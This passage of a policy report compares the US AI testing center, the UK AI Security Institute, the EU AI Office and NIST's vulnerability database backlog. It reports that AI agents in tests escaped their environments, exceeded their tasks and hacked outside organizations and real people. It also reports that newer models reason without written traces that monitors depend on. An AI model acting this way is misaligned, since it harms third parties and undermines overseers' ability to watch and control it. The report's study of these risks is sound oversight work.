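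The center is short of staff mostly because it is short of money. Even with slow federal hiring, a budget of $28 million rather than $10 million would let it employ more testers, test more models, and spend longer on each.

More money would have done much less for the center's influence in 2026. The center had already tested Mythos when the government blocked it, and a budget of $84 million would not have required Bessent or Wiles to read the results or lifted the order to stop publishing. For its tests to change decisions or reach the public, the center mainly needed authority and a White House willing to use it. The president could have provided much of that without a new law by telling officials to wait for the center's results and letting it publish them.

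## The UK AI Security Institute

Legacy systems alone do not stop a state from monitoring AI. Britain has many old government computers, but it also has one of the world's largest government bodies for testing AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The old systems did not hold UK AISI back because the government built it almost entirely apart from them.

### Britain's legacy systems

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses UK AISI, published its *State of digital government review* in January 2025. The review drew on input from more than 500 leaders in 120 public organizations. It estimated that legacy systems made up 28 percent of systems in central government departments in 2024, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The share ranged from 10 to 60 percent across organizations, and reached 70 percent in some police forces.

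These figures are rough because nobody keeps a full register of the old systems. About 15 percent of respondents could not estimate how many they had.

The government calls a legacy system "red-rated" if it is likely to fail and likely to do serious damage when it does. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports a finding from the think tank Re:State that nearly a quarter of 319 assessed systems were red-rated. The figure covers only systems assessed under a framework for legacy IT, although the headline suggests it covers all government systems. According to DSIT, 28 percent of red-rated systems had no funding for repairs. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reports that half of central government's IT spending goes on maintaining legacy systems.

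Even when a department sets money aside to fix an old system, it often spends the money on something else. The driver licensing agency, for example, put off its modernization and moved funds to keep up with new policy on electric vehicles.

The public sector also struggled to hire digital and data staff. Half of its recruitment campaigns for these jobs failed in 2024, up from 22 percent in 2019. Technical architects, who design large IT systems, earned 35 percent less than in the private sector, a gap of about £30,000 a year. Limits on headcount pushed departments toward contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent employees. From these numbers alone, one would expect a British office for testing frontier models to have trouble hiring.

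### How the government set the institute apart

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November. The next government, led by a different party, kept it. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus toward national security and crime, according to ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

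UK AISI is part of DSIT, but it says its founders designed it to work "like a startup in the government". It has long-term funding commitments and a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million), compared with roughly $10 million for the US center. The UK budget is close to IFP's estimate of what a US center with the full range of tasks would cost. An evaluation office spends mostly on salaries and computing, which are running costs, and departments told DSIT that they find it harder to get funds for running things than for building them.

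The institute has more than 100 technical staff and pays those below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. That is more than twice what a technical architect earns elsewhere in government, which is about £56,000 if DSIT measured the 35 percent gap against private pay. AI companies offer far more, and The New York Times reports that many of the institute's employees gave up packages worth millions for what some call a "tour of duty". The chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold shares in Anthropic to take the job.

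The institute is much bigger than its American counterpart, and pay probably doesn't explain the difference. A salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) is close to the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale. The British government funded many more jobs at that level, and they came with early access to unreleased models and a route to the prime minister. Recruiting is still hard, and staff who join for a limited term eventually leave.

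The institute has priority access to government computing through the AI Research Resource and the program for the largest class of supercomputer. Together these are worth more than £1.5 billion, though the institute shares them with other researchers. They are most useful for running open-weight models and the institute's own experiments, since a closed model usually runs on its developer's machines.

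The institute also wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and published the code. The US center used Inspect to test GLM-5.2, and several other national institutes use it too (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The engineers who run the tests also maintain the software, so they can change it themselves when a new kind of model appears. The FBI, by contrast, had to go through a contractor for every change to the Virtual Case File.

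The institute has close ties to the rest of government. Adam Beaumont, its interim director when The New York Times visited in May 2026, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, helps design the institute's hacking tests. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

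These arrangements proved useful in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely let a model try to break in. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a UK AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Its engineers had left a way in for the model to find, so the result did not show that a model could get into a network whose owners had tried to close every way in.

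The institute built Zero Energy to answer that question. It spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a company, and nobody planted a weakness in it. The models had to work without human help.

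| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute published these results on December 1. It had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack. Still, of the three models tested on this hardened, unmonitored network, only the two newer ones broke in.

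Twelve runs of the test at the median price cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of engineers' work. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". His staff will soon have to build a harder test to tell the next models apart.

Computing costs matter more when a model fails at a task. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). If a model fails after $200 of computing, the tester still doesn't know what it could do with $20,000. An office with little money could therefore have found that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerous, but it would have had more trouble showing that a weaker model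 was not dangerous.

### Models that are harder to monitor

On December 2 the institute published a second report, on what it calls monitorability. This is how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether that is what they intended. Companies often use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. This works less well if the monitored model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

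*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One measure is how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out its working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

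Zero Energy was a single test of three models, but this report required a series of tests. The institute described the risk in May and then tracked it by testing successive unreleased models. It could not have measured the trend if it had seen models only occasionally. The finding is also a problem for the institute, because its evaluators rely on written reasoning too.

### The August incident

UK AISI had a serious computer problem in 2026, though the computers involved were not old. In August it reported that AI agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access to give them the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents misused that access.

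The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Several of its teams then worked with the NCSC to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and reconsider the design of the tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

For those weeks, a lack of secure computing held up the riskiest tests, even though the institute had the staff, budget and models to run them. But the first phase of repairs took only weeks, while some of the US agencies on GAO's list expect to need years. The institute had its own engineers, who had built the system recently and knew it well, and it could call on the NCSC for help. It could also stop the tests while it fixed the problem, whereas a tax office can't stop collecting taxes.

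### Access by consent

No law obliges a company to give UK AISI a model, so the institute's access depends on what companies agree to provide. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train leading models. But the institute says its partnerships give it "privileged access" to how developers work.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a shorter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,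 adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not have been the only cause.

The US government reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, so the lasting damage seems small. But the institute could have done nothing if the White House had refused to change its position.

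A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. Such a law might not have helped in September, since an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could have obeyed Washington and released the model in Britain later. The AI Security Institute isn't asking for such powers. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and would rather help them write technical standards. This makes some sense, because companies may show more to a partner than to a regulator that could fine them, and the institute has little to gain from threats it can't carry out.

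### Solving the legacy problem or avoiding it

Avoiding the government's legacy IT was enough for UK AISI's evaluation work. Replacing all of it would not have let the institute test any more models in 2026. The limits on its testing that autumn were the security of its own test systems and then, for 17 days, the need for consent from American companies and the US government.

The institute takes little money away from repairing old systems. Its £66 million in funding is about 0.25% of the £26 billion the public sector spent on technology in 2023.

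However, the approach works partly because the institute is small. The public sector has about 97,000 digital and data workers, and giving even a third of them a £30,000 raise would cost almost £1 billion a year, about 15 times the institute's budget. There is little sign that the government has given ordinary regulators similar pay, funding or freedom, and it tends to put new money into other specialist programs. An October 2026 plan gave £415 million to four security programs, including £70 million for a center on software vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). The model has spread more easily abroad, where ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

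Regulators can still use the institute's findings, and Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into British regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to also help define how private firms should test AI for critical infrastructure. They concede that this would need a political decision to widen its mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. A hundred or so people can't both test frontier models and supply the expertise that every other regulator lacks.

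A separate unit would find other monitoring tasks harder than evaluating models. An evaluation team needs only a model and some computers, but tracking chips requires records from other parts of government. HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, has COBOL systems that need extra software before they can share data. A British chip register that relied on customs records might be held back by these systems, even if the register itself were new.

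Legacy IT also limits how quickly the government can act on the institute's results. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organizations, including government departments, to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. One department's chief information officer had told DSIT that many of the department's core networks were too obsolete to meet basic security requirements. Departments will need much longer to replace their badly defended networks than the four days the institute took to test GPT-6.2 Astra on a well-defended one.

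## The EU AI Office and hired evaluators

The European Union, unlike Britain, can legally force AI companies to cooperate. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Nobody could punish a company for ignoring those duties until August 2, 2026, when the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them. But the Office has a smaller safety team than UK AISI and pays outside organizations to do much of its testing.

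### What the Office can demand

The Office can test a company's models, order the company to supply information and require it to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

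The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of testing. It came into force on August 10, eight days after enforcement began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission tells the developer what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the servers that run the model, and anything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, since the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model on them.

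Neither the US center nor UK AISI can insist on anything close to this.

The Commission can use these powers without opening a formal case. It needs to open one only to impose a fine, and must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case if there is enough initial evidence that the company broke the rules.

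### Staff and advisers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and more than 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Its safety unit has little more than one person for each, though few of these providers make frontier models.

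The Office also relies on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, most of whom work at universities. The European Commission says it chose at most three people from any one country and preferred the underrepresented gender among equally qualified candidates. Members serve for two years and can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the twelve months before enforcement began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel's members until June 1, 2026, when ten of those months had passed (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

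### Buying evaluations

In 2025 the Office invited bids for six contracts, or lots, to help with testing models. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Hacking | €2.0 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over a model | €1.8 million |
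| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Risks to society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for the first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause a particular kind of harm and at what level of ability the danger becomes serious. It then adapts public tests and writes new ones that only the Commission may see. It also briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents. The Office can separately order more elaborate work, such as an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

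The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) names two partners and three subcontractors. The lot on risks to society went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the Office prepare its code of practice for AI developers. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps firms bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually go to standard consultants who know the paperwork but not the subject, though specialists won the weapons lot.

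The contracts are worth only €9.08 million over three years. That is about €3 million a year, which would pay for roughly ten people at IFP's estimate of what a technical employee costs. The weapons lot would pay for about two, and six organizations share it. Contractors may be able to do more with the money by reusing existing tests, but UK AISI spends more than twenty times the contracts' combined annual value each year.

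The purchase was also slow compared with the pace of new models. The tender was public by July 20, 2025, and bids were due on August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Technopolis held its first meeting with the Office in January 2026, and FAR.AI announced its selection on February 2. The Office therefore took at least five months to go from an open tender to a contractor at work. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during that time, in December 2025, and by the following November it had also released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate of about one new model every three months.

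The Office does not have to repeat the tender for each model, because the contracts run for three years and include tests on demand. The bigger problem is that the tests go out of date, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy.

The contractors had six or seven months before enforcement began. Neither they nor the Office seems to have published what the contractors delivered in that time. SecureBio (2026), one of FAR.AI's partners, planned to supply existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, which could have been ready quickly. It also planned to write new tests and compare models' scores with those of human experts, which takes longer.

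### Reporting serious incidents

Suppose a hospital uses software built on a frontier model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the software makes a fatal mistake. The AI Act classes this software as high-risk, so the company that sells it would report the death to the authority of the country where it happened, within the Act's fixed deadlines. But if a frontier model breaks out of its developer's test environment and damages another company's computers, the developer reports to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it must do so "without undue delay" and describe what it is doing about the problem.

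National authorities will probably receive few reports about high-risk systems for now. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that an amending law postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission also reminds member states that enforcement depends on their naming the national authorities properly and giving them enough resources, which suggests not all of them had done so by August 2026.

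OpenAI's record shows that the duty to report incidents is still uncertain. In May 2026 its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Soares treats a formal report as required, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that by early September OpenAI had filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required.

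Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Incidents in which a model escapes but harms nobody are the most likely to go unreported, because the Act mainly covers harm that has already happened.

The Office needs a clearer threshold for when companies must report incidents. A better reporting portal would not have settled whether OpenAI owed a report on RubyGems. In August the Office opened other ways to learn about incidents: a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, a tool for public complaints, and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

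### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

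The Commission wanted more detail about the attacks and asked whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. On October 9 it also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control over models.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Four months after it got its powers, the Office had apparently not yet used its right to test either company's models. Google said in September that one of its models had accessed three companies' systems during a test, but the reported investigations do not include Google.

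The companies' main defense would probably be that the AI Act exempts research. They could argue that the Act regulates products, that most of its duties begin when a company puts something on the market, and that it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Since the agents escaped during tests, the Act would not have applied. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

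The Commission, by contrast, told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On this reading, a developer can break the law before selling anything, because it should have foreseen that the model might escape. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

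The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The drafters probably meant this exception for planned trials, so it may not cover an agent's unplanned attack on a real company. The Commission's reading fits better with duties meant to prevent loss of control, since a model can escape before its release. But the wording about research is broad, and a court could well side with the companies. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on the market, or if the company released it soon after the attack without fixing the problem.

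Even if the Commission wins, some of its powers are poorly suited to these incidents. Banning a model from the European market does not stop its developer from testing it in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead require specific precautions, such as keeping models off the internet until the company has fixed its safety problems.

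Until August 2026 the Office was limited mainly by its legal authority. Companies could decline its requests, and more staff or money would not have changed that. Its main limit now is less clear. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The unclear research exemption also limits it, at least for unreleased models. A larger staff might have assessed the companies' replies sooner, but it could not have removed the legal doubt. Old computers have played no visible part. The Office is new, and it is buying its testing software, and help running it in the cloud, under lot 6.

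### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

The AI Office still decides what to test and pays for the work. American proposals to license or accredit private auditors, such as the draft Great American AI Act, would leave more to private firms.

Licensing suits a government that is short of engineers, because examining a few auditing firms takes less work than examining every model. Private firms can also pay more than the civil service and hire faster. However, a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can drop one that finds too many problems. The threat of losing their licenses is supposed to keep auditors from being lenient, but it works only if the government can recognize a careless audit.

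AI companies have also invited in outside evaluators without a law requiring it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

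This is a clear improvement on the six-day outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because people who work inside a company for months can see how it trains and contains its models, and they may notice a problem nobody thought to ask about. They also started work without waiting for a legislature to act.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank. METR can publish a worrying finding, but acting on it is up to Anthropic or a government. Anthropic also agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it. EU law lets the Commission demand the same level of access, so it could in principle send its own examiners.

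The Commission would have trouble finding experienced people with no ties to the industry. Before it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement now applies to all four of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, sits on the Scientific Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. The rules do not automatically exclude people with industry ties, and excluding them all might leave the Commission with evaluators who have never tested a frontier model.

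Different governments also hire the same firms. SecureBio had a contract with the US testing center before it won its European one. Using the same firm saves work, but if SecureBio's tests missed a way of misusing a model, both governments could miss it.

### Checking the contractors

A government that hires evaluators still needs some engineers of its own. Suppose a contractor gives a model 300 hacking tasks and reports that the model failed nearly all of them. The model may lack the skill, or the contractor may have set it up badly. Two engineers at the AI Office could rerun 30 tasks picked at random. If the contractor had botched one task in ten, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of including at least one botched task. The Office needs access to the model, some computing power and people who can recognize a botched run, but far fewer than a hundred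 staff.

Rerunning tasks would not show that they were too easy, or that the contractor gave the model too little computing power to succeed. So the Office also has to understand the subject well enough to choose the tests and decide how much computing power the model gets. It can't leave these choices entirely to the contractor, which may prefer tests it already owns.

The contracts expire around the end of 2028. By then the Office's own staff should be able to run the tests and change the software without the contractors. Otherwise the Office will depend on whoever holds the contract, as the FBI did with the Virtual Case File.

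A company facing a fine will also look for mistakes in the evidence against it. The EU's rules let outside technical experts hired by the company inspect the Commission's file, including documents the company may not see. If the case depends on a contractor's test, someone at the Office must be able to explain how the contractor got the result and why a different set-up would not have changed it.

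## The National Vulnerability Database and its backlog

The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce incident reporting only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it would handle a large number of reports. The US government has much more experience with reports of security flaws in software and hardware. NIST, which houses the center for testing AI models, also catalogs these flaws in the public National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Since early 2024, reports of new flaws have arrived faster than NIST's analysts can process them.

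### From a flaw to a database entry

Someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which the cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors and the nonprofit MITRE maintains. The program gives the flaw a number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is a flaw in Windows that the WannaCry attack exploited in 2017.

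NIST's software copies each new record into the NVD within about an hour. An analyst then adds four kinds of information, a step that NIST calls enrichment:

- a score for how severe the flaw is
- the type of mistake that caused it
- the affected products and versions, in a format that software can read
- links to public information about it

Suppose a hospital has a few thousand programs on its computers. Its security software compares them with the product names in the NVD and warns the staff about any match. If nobody has added the product names to an entry, the staff get no warning unless the hospital pays for another source or someone reads the entry. Federal agencies and companies use the data the same way. NIST counted an average of about 300,000 visitors a day in the month before April 7, 2026.

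### How the backlog began

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Until 2024 the analysts, who work for a contractor, could generally keep up. In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contractor by February 2024. They didn't have one until May 2024, and the new analysts didn't finish training until November.

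The database also lost about half its funding when CISA, which had contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, contributed nothing the next year. According to the inspector general, the head of the NVD's division was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST disputes this, saying the division did ask and received one-time sums of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. NIST's leaders did not transfer money for the new contract until more than a month after enrichment had nearly stopped. In one month of early 2024, analysts processed only 199 of 3,370 new flaws, according to OODA Loop's *An Overview of the NIST NVD Backlog Debacle* (2024).

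NIST then announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, which required processing about 6,200 flaws a month. It had no internal plan for this, and through 2025 it never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimates that even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have processed only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

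NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. But 48,171 new entries arrived that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST says submissions increased by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. The true increase was probably about 163 percent, because the published total for 2020 was around 18,300, and 48,171 is 263 percent of that. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

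News reports often put the NVD's staff at 21. The figure comes from Tanya Brewer, then the program's manager, who said at a conference in early 2024 that the staff had stayed at 21 while submissions grew, The Record reported. It may be out of date, because a year later a NIST official said the team was back to full strength but would not give a number, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges*. The team also includes software developers and people who work on standards, so the number of analysts is unclear.

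### The April 2026 triage

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST enriches them only if someone asks by email and an analyst has time. It also no longer routinely scores flaws that the submitter has already scored for severity.

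NIST moved the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and did not say how many there were. If the team kept up its 2025 pace, the backlog would have been about 30,000 entries by March.

There is a good case for this policy. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, according to the security company VulnCheck, cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), so most of the analysts' work had gone into flaws that nobody used. Federal agencies also depend less on NIST's severity scores than they used to. In June 2026, CISA told them to set their deadlines based on whether the flawed system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them.

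But nobody knows in advance which flaws will be in the 1.4 percent. A flaw in a program that only hospitals use might not get priority until someone has attacked a hospital. There is also less time to find out, because the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

NIST did not always work quickly on priority flaws either. The inspector general checked 226 flaws that CISA had listed as already exploited and considered one weekday a reasonable time to enrich each. NIST took longer for 34 percent of them. That standard is strict, but any delay reduced the two weeks that federal agencies had to fix such flaws.

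### How fast the backlog grows

If A new entries arrive each year and the analysts can process C, a backlog that starts at B<sub>0</sub> will after t years be

B = B<sub>0</sub> + (A − C)t.

In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast close to 60,000 new CVEs for the year, according to Computer Weekly. If 59,000 arrived and the analysts could handle 42,000, the backlog would grow by about 1,400 a month, from 27,000 at the start of 2026 to 44,000 at the end. The analysts would have to become 40 percent more productive to stop it from growing.

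The forecast was far too low. FIRST raised it to about 66,000 CVEs in June, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by November 13. At that average pace, the year would end with about 115,000. The table shows how much the backlog would grow or shrink each year if NIST still tried to enrich everything.

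| Gain in productivity | Entries processed a year | Change with 59,000 arrivals | Change with 115,000 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42,000 | +17,000 | +73,000 |
| 20% | 50,400 | +8,600 | +64,600 |
| 45% | 60,900 | −1,900 | +54,100 |
| 100% | 84,000 | −25,000 | +31,000 |
| 200% | 126,000 | −67,000 | −11,000 |

With 59,000 arrivals, NIST would have needed 14 years to clear 27,000 backlogged entries if it had repeated its 2025 gain, or 13 months if it had doubled its productivity. With 115,000 arrivals, it would have to nearly triple its output to keep up.

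Under the new policy, NIST can keep up at its 2025 pace if no more than about 37 percent of new flaws meet the priority criteria. It is unclear how many do.

Dropping the duplicate severity scores helps, but not enough. The inspector general estimates that analysts spend 80 percent of their time on scoring and product names, and more than half of their time on product names alone. Scoring must therefore take less than 30 percent, so even if the analysts stopped scoring completely, they could process at most 43 percent more entries.

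### AI and the flood of reports

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI tools for finding flaws drive "a majority of what we're seeing", Cornelißen reports. By November 9, VulnCheck had attributed only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic's Glasswing program, the best-known such project. Most of the others presumably come from the many researchers and companies that now use such tools. Google counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites causes other than AI, such as the growing amount of software and organizations catching up on their own old reports.

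AI explains little of what happened in early 2024, though NIST's lawyers complained that the inspector general had ignored AI's part in the original backlog. In one month of that period, 3,370 flaws arrived and analysts processed 199. The 2025 team, which averaged 3,500 a month, could have handled all the new arrivals.

AI also produces false reports. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake CVEs still reached the NVD, and one had the highest possible severity score. Someone who understands the program has to disprove each fake flaw, even though inventing one with AI takes very little effort.

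AI could also do much of the enrichment. Most of the analysts' time goes into writing product names in NIST's format, which even large software companies often get wrong. A model could read a company's announcement, identify the affected versions, look them up in NIST's dictionary of product names and draft the entry for an analyst to check. If AI took over product names and severity scores completely, the same analysts could in theory process five times as many entries, or 210,000 a year. The real gain would be smaller because someone would have to check the results.

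Severity scores may be harder to automate reliably. The inspector general had three specialists score 69 flaws. Each flaw was scored twice, and the two scores matched exactly for only eight. An AI model was about as inconsistent. NIST responds that its analysts train for months and double-check every score. That may well make them more consistent, but they still have only public information to work from, as would a model.

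NIST has started building such tools, including V-etalon, which uses AI to help enrich entries (NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*). In August 2026 it asked the public 30 questions about modernizing the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST promised early results from an AI workflow at a September webinar, but no figures on how much time the workflow saves seem to be public. Meanwhile, the number of new flaws per month had doubled.

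### Contract, staff, software or volume

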